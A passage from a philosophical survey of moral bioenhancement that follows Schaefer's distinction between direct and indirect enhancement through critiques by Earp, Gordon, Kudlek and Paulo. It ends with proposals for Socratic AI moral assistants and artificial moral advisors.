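An indirect enhancer still has to judge which processes work. Schaefer claims that such judgments are much less controversial than judgments about what is right, but his claim is hard to defend in the case of bias.

Schaefer and Savulescu define bias as taking into account factors that aren't relevant to a moral judgment, so the enhancer must know which factors are relevant. They answer that this assumption is "second-order" and still allows people to reach a wide range of actual judgments, and that nearly everyone agrees about cases such as racism. But ruling out race as a factor settles a question that Schaefer used in 2015 as an example of what direct enhancers presuppose.

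Schaefer and Savulescu therefore offer a second, more neutral definition, on which people are biased when they take into account factors that they themselves consider irrelevant. A drug that helped Douglas's judge, James, ignore a defendant's race would count as indirect enhancement, because James already thinks that race shouldn't matter. However, a convinced racist would not be biased by this definition. Schaefer and Savulescu reply that such people are now relatively rare, and that learning more facts or thinking harder about fairness might still change their minds. They also admit that the definition would only partly cover disputed cases, such as whether it is a bias to put one's fellow citizens first.

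Some people also reject parts of the standard of reasoning. Schaefer mentions dialetheists, who believe that some contradictions are true, and members of certain faith traditions. He responds that an indirect enhancer claims only that consistent people are better at finding out what is valuable, and doesn't ask anyone to value consistency for its own sake. Schaefer thinks teaching this claim threatens individuality no more than teaching history or science does.

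Schaefer and Savulescu add that dialetheism is not a moral view, so rejecting it doesn't prejudge any moral question. Dialetheists also care about logic, though they have a different account of it. Schaefer and Savulescu also note that even dogmatic religions need openness to win converts, and that believers who refuse to give up their faith usually think it has survived the objections.

The comparison with history and science is the weakest of these answers. Historians can check a date against documents, but Schaefer himself says nobody can verify a moral view without making further moral assumptions. If a believer thinks scripture is a better guide to morality than her own reasoning, the enhancer can't show her a record of which method has been right more often.

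This also makes it hard to tell whether a programme has worked. As with the anti-bias pill, an enhancer who checked the moral results would make the programme direct, so she can check only the process. Schaefer acknowledges this drawback. In his thesis, he accepts that if someone started stealing after the enhancement, the enhancer couldn't call it a failure, and if the person became very generous, she couldn't call it a success. He suggests that results which look terrible to us might be real improvements that our own biases prevent us from recognising.

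Schaefer considers an exception for extreme cases. An enhancer might adjust the process if its results seemed immensely bad, provided that the people undergoing it had agreed beforehand and that her reasons for thinking the process reliable were still mainly theoretical. But he acknowledges that an enhancer in a society that accepted slavery might find that better reasoning turned people into abolitionists, regard this as a catastrophe, and adjust the process to prevent it. He thinks later generations could still correct the mistake, though more slowly. He doubts the exception would be needed, since he expects the methods he recommends to change people gradually.

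### Education and research

Both papers favour moral teaching that leaves the conclusions to the students. Schaefer and Savulescu suggest more classes in logic and in recognising bias, and perhaps training in empathy. They would also use the six capacities to help select people for roles that require moral judgment. For example, lawyers already question potential jurors about their biases, and could also look for people who can follow a complicated argument.

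Schaefer recommends that biomedical research focus less on making people altruistic or non-violent and more on improving how they understand and analyse moral issues. Schaefer and Savulescu likewise call for research into biological ways of improving the six capacities. They think such methods are possible in principle but far from ready. They take no side on whether scientists should also study non-procedural moral bioenhancement, such as the drugs for altruism that Persson and Savulescu had hoped for.

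The evidence in Schaefer's thesis suggests that drugs were still far from improving moral reasoning. He cites studies in which methylphenidate, sold as Ritalin, improved some kinds of memory but didn't help people recognise patterns or weigh risks against rewards. If a drug did improve moral reasoning, he would let the state subsidise it or even offer it to everyone by default, as long as people could refuse.

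## How later authors used and questioned the distinction

Schaefer classified enhancements by what the enhancer is trying to achieve. Later authors have focused more on how much moral thinking people still do for themselves when a drug or machine helps them. Earp, Douglas and Savulescu (2017), in *Moral Neuroenhancement*, quote Schaefer's 2015 article and compare it with their own view. Kudlek (2022), in *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement*, also discusses the article.

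Two less closely connected works don't cite Schaefer's 2015 article. Paulo's *Moral-Epistemic Enhancement* (2018) responds to papers that Schaefer wrote with Savulescu. *Moral enhancement and cheapened achievement* (Gordon, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar position without citing Schaefer at all, although Earp and Savulescu are among its authors.

### Controlling empathy

Many proposals for moral bioenhancement would strengthen a trait such as empathy or a sense of fairness. Earp and colleagues call these first-order capacities and doubt that having more of them reliably makes anyone a better person. They compare empathy to hearing, since very sensitive hearing would be a curse for someone trapped in a noisy place. Grief counsellors who can't distance themselves from their clients' pain may become exhausted and do their jobs worse. Empathy can also mislead people about where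 help is most needed, as when they send money for one named child's operation but ignore a cut in hospital funding that will cause more deaths.

Earp and colleagues would therefore prefer to improve second-order capacities, which control the first-order ones. For empathy, this means knowing when it is morally desirable to feel it or act on it, and being able to summon or suppress it accordingly. A counsellor with this control could feel empathy for a client during a session and then put it aside before the next one.

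They say their view shares some features with Schaefer's. He objected to instilling particular motives, much as they object to boosting particular traits, and they think his indirect approach has an aim consistent with theirs. But the two distinctions don't quite match. Suppose a trainer teaches donors to discount their sympathy for the named child and give wherever their money will save the most lives. The donors gain control over their empathy, but the trainer has decided when they should use it, and many people would dispute that decision. This is direct enhancement by Schaefer's definition, though it would be indirect if the trainer helped donors work out for themselves when empathy should guide them.

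### Is a pill worse than an upbringing?

Earp and colleagues agree with much of what Schaefer says. They think there would be strong reasons against any enhancement that impaired people's ability to deliberate. They also use his defence of disagreement to answer critics who worry that nobody can settle what counts as a moral improvement. They accept that reducing akrasia, or weakness of will, is usually good, but they add that it would have been better if Heinrich Himmler had been weaker-willed.

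Earp and colleagues mainly criticise Schaefer's claim that direct enhancement bypasses reasoning. They are "not confident that this fear is justified", because moral education often instils particular values too. Parents teach small children not to hit before the children can understand why, and the reasons may come later. They think anyone who objects to direct enhancement needs to show that it would be significantly different from such teaching, or worse.

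Schaefer can reply to part of this criticism, because his article already extends the objections to dogmatic moral teaching in schools. Showing that a pill resembles such teaching wouldn't make the pill acceptable to him. He also suggests that people have more control over social influence than over biological enhancement. They can decide whether to listen to an argument, and can sometimes resist pressure to conform. A drug changes how someone thinks before she can accept or reject the change. She might later compensate by trusting her altered intuitions less, but only if she knows the drug has affected them.

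This answer is reasonable when the comparison is with adults, but it works less well for small children, who have little control over what their parents instil in them. Children's limited autonomy may explain why Schaefer gives parents more leeway, but it doesn't show that a drug would interfere with reasoning any more than a dogmatic upbringing does.

Earp and colleagues suggest that voluntary enhancement could address the concern, and they note that Schaefer seems open to this. He is, but mainly when people want to bring their inclinations into line with their own considered judgments. He argues that some direct enhancement would be objectionable even without coercion, because people who willingly give up reasoning lose something of great value to them. Earp and colleagues also describe his worry about dissent as being about everyone being forced to hold similar views, but he meant it to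 cover subsidies and persuasion campaigns as well.

### Drugs that help people learn

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued that someone who reads Tolstoy may learn reasons to be less judgmental, while someone who takes a pill has merely changed her feelings. Earp and colleagues reply with the case of someone who reads Tolstoy while taking a pill. The pill might make the moral lessons clearer or more compelling, but she would still have to read the book and think about it. They call the drug's role in this case facilitating rather than determining.

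They think that moral enhancement with drugs or brain stimulation is most promising when it meets at least three conditions:

- The drug or device supplements established forms of moral learning.
- It leaves people able to reflect critically on any insights they seem to gain.
- Researchers have studied its risks and benefits thoroughly, and the people using it have given valid consent.

Earp and colleagues don't claim that any existing drug meets all three. They suggest that modafinil and methylphenidate, which some people take to improve concentration, might meet them in the future if combined with moral education.

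They cite as a precedent coming-of-age rituals in which young people take hallucinogens, partly to heighten moral learning and bond the group. They also mention ayahuasca, a hallucinogenic brew that may help initiates appreciate a shaman's teachings. These are good examples of drugs working together with teaching, but the elders presumably know what they want the initiates to learn, which would make the rituals direct enhancement by Schaefer's definition. A drug that makes one set of teachings more compelling to a whole generation could also reduce dissent, even though everyone who takes it is still thinking.

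### Cheapened achievements

Gordon and colleagues develop the idea of facilitation in response to a different objection, that enhancement makes achievements less valuable. Someone who climbs a mountain seems to have achieved more than someone who takes a helicopter to the top, and becoming a better person might be similar. They imagine two women, Alison and Beth, who are both bad-tempered, dishonest and prone to xenophobia. Alison spends years working on her character, while Beth takes a pill that instantly gives her the beliefs and dispositions Alison will eventually have.

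Gordon and colleagues accept that Beth may deserve less credit, because her pill is "determinative", meaning that it produces the improvement without her needing to grasp the reasons for it. They also cite an experiment by Lucas, Douglas and Faber, in which participants praised good actions less when the person acting had undergone moral bioenhancement. This seemed to be mainly because enhanced people had made less effort. But the experiment used examples such as a surgically implanted "moral pacemaker", which Gordon and colleagues consider as unrealistic as Beth's pill.

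Losing some credit might also be justified. Gordon and colleagues suggest that no one should suffer mistreatment while Alison slowly improves herself. Persson and Savulescu are similarly willing to give up some freedom to prevent serious harm.

Gordon and colleagues think that more realistic enhancers, such as psychedelic drugs, would avoid the objection because they would require effort. Participants in a trial that used psilocybin to help people stop smoking said in interviews afterwards that they had gained insight into why they smoked. One said that she hadn't changed her values, "just remembered more of them". Schaefer would have little reason to object to a drug that helped people act on values they already held.

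Other people have kept authoritarian views or become radicalised after taking psychedelics. Gordon and colleagues treat this as further evidence that the drugs facilitate change without determining it. But a drug could push some users towards tolerance and others towards extremism without either group thinking more carefully about their views. Gordon and colleagues also mention that psychedelics can make people more suggestible, so whoever guides a session may considerably influence what participants conclude.

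Their second example is virtual reality. In one study, people watched an immersive film about refugee children, while a control group watched a different film. The researchers found no direct change in empathy or compassion, but viewers of the immersive film relied less on personal interest and more on general moral principles in their reasoning. They also gave more weight to care and the avoidance of harm. The shift towards general principles might count as better reasoning, though that depends on the standard used. Giving more weight to care and the avoidance of harm is a change in what people value, so making the film to produce that change would be direct enhancement.

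### Determinative is not the same as direct

Gordon and colleagues sometimes use "direct" and "determinative" together, but neither means quite what Schaefer means by "direct". The pill for confirmation bias would be determinative for that bias because it requires no effort, yet Schaefer counts it as indirect. If the state in Bublitz's example asked audiences to discuss its film about refugees, the film would have a facilitating role, but the programme could still be direct in Schaefer's sense.

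If viewers really do think about the film, Gordon and colleagues have a good answer to the complaint that the viewers' moral improvement isn't their own achievement. But that answer doesn't address Schaefer's worry about a state that promotes one moral view to everyone, because a population could reflect carefully on the same film and end up agreeing.

An anonymous reviewer pointed out that the determinative and facilitative kinds can also be hard to tell apart. Anger often stops people from considering moral reasons, so a drug that simply made someone less quick-tempered might help her reason, even though she did nothing to become calmer. Gordon and colleagues reply that she may deserve little credit for her calmer temper, apart from having chosen to take the drug, but she can deserve credit for how she uses it. Their example is a person with ADHD and violent outbursts who finds that methylphenidate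 lets him think about consequences before he reacts.

This is a sensible reply, but it means that a single drug can be determinative for one change and facilitative for another. Schaefer would classify the same case by why someone supplied the drug. A doctor would be practising indirect enhancement if she wanted to help the patient follow his own judgment, and direct enhancement if she had decided that the patient ought to be less angry.

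### Feasibility and social effects

Kudlek thinks moral bioenhancement should meet three requirements before anyone can set aside the strongest doubts about whether it is permissible. It should be coherent and effective, not conflict with fundamental moral values, and be compatible with equality and justice.

Schaefer's indirect approach does best on the second requirement. Kudlek says that it resembles the account given by Earp and colleagues in many ways. If indirect enhancement improves reasoning without committing people to particular beliefs, it would remove the threat to healthy disagreement, help people better understand why they should act morally, and leave them more room for autonomous decisions. Schaefer himself was slightly more cautious. He said that indirect enhancement greatly reduces the risk of will-substitution but does not eliminate it, because the enhancer still imposes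 ideas about how to reason.

On the first requirement, Kudlek calls this kind of neuroenhancement "overly speculative on empirical grounds" and says that one may doubt whether such sophisticated interventions are feasible at all. Testing whether they work is also difficult. Kudlek illustrates the requirements with Jane, a would-be terrorist who volunteers for treatment to increase her altruism and strengthen her sense of justice. The treatment succeeds if she recognises that her plan is wrong and abandons it, and fails if it makes her more devoted to her cause. This test suits a direct enhancement like Jane's. An indirect enhancer, who can check only the process, could show that Jane had become better at spotting contradictions, but many people would want to know whether she still planned the attack.

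Kudlek also leaves the social effects open. Critics of moral bioenhancement have worried that it would give some people unfair access to political power, or that society would hold everyone to higher standards and blame the unenhanced for failing to meet them. Improving reasoning instead of altruism wouldn't obviously prevent either problem. Schaefer and Savulescu suggested using the six capacities they list to help select people for roles that require moral judgment. If only the rich could afford to improve those capacities, such selection would favour them.

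### Perspective-taking

Paulo looks for a moral enhancement that almost all ethicists could accept. By "ethicists" he means people whose ethical beliefs are reasonably widely shared among academics. Empathy doesn't qualify, even though ethics classes in Austrian schools aim to teach it. He points out that schools can be wrong, and that some have taught creationism.

He finds Schaefer and Savulescu's procedural approach more promising but thinks its name is misleading. The approach aims to improve how people deliberate, without targeting particular views, motives or dispositions. He therefore regards it as a contribution to moral epistemology, the study of how people can know what is right, and calls it "moral-epistemic enhancement". The new name makes it clearer that someone could become better at judging what is right without becoming more likely to do it. It also fits the 2016 framework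 better than it fits Schaefer's original proposal, which included akrasia reduction.

Paulo's own candidate is perspective-taking. He thinks it almost always improves moral decision-making, and both traditional and biomedical methods could strengthen it. He doesn't claim that people who are better at it will always decide better than everyone else, since an unenhanced person's gut feeling might happen to be right.

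His proposal is close to what Schaefer and Savulescu call empathetic understanding, but broader. It includes both imagining how another person feels and imagining how one would feel in that person's place. The second can mislead when the two people differ, which is why Schaefer and Savulescu dropped a similar requirement of Rawls's.

An enhancer would also have to decide whose perspectives people should practise taking. Paulo reasonably limits his discussion to other humans to keep the topic manageable. But a school that taught only human perspectives might influence what its students thought about eating meat. Ethicists who agree that perspective-taking is useful may still disagree about how to teach it.

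### Artificial moral assistants

Gordon and colleagues' third example is an AI assistant that Francisco Lara and Jan Deckers proposed in 2020. It would ask the user relevant questions, provide information and point out flaws in her arguments, much as Socrates did. It wouldn't start from a particular ethical position, and the user would be free to reject its advice. In 2021, Lara proposed procedural criteria meant to keep such an assistant neutral.

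Alberto Giubilini and Savulescu's "artificial moral advisor", proposed in 2018, would instead recommend answers based on the user's own values. Suppose a nurse discovers that a colleague has been taking medicine home for a sick relative. If she has told the advisor that she values loyalty above rules, it might recommend keeping quiet. The Socratic assistant might ask whether she would also keep quiet about a colleague she disliked.

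Gordon and colleagues connect the Socratic assistant with facilitation, but don't discuss how it relates to Schaefer's distinction. Neither the Socratic assistant nor the adviser requires its designers to decide whether the nurse should report her colleague, so neither is necessarily direct enhancement. But only the Socratic assistant is designed to make her better at moral reasoning. The adviser could help her apply her values consistently without making her better at questioning them. If Huckleberry Finn had told the adviser that helping Jim wronged Jim's owner, it might have recommended turning Jim in. A Socratic assistant could at least have asked him why he believed that.

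Such an assistant could still steer people through its choice of questions. If it kept asking the nurse about patients who might go without medicine, but never about the sick relative, it would push her towards reporting her colleague without telling her to. Procedural criteria would therefore need to cover which questions the assistant asks, as well as whether it gives its own opinion. One rule might require it to challenge whichever answer the user is leaning towards.
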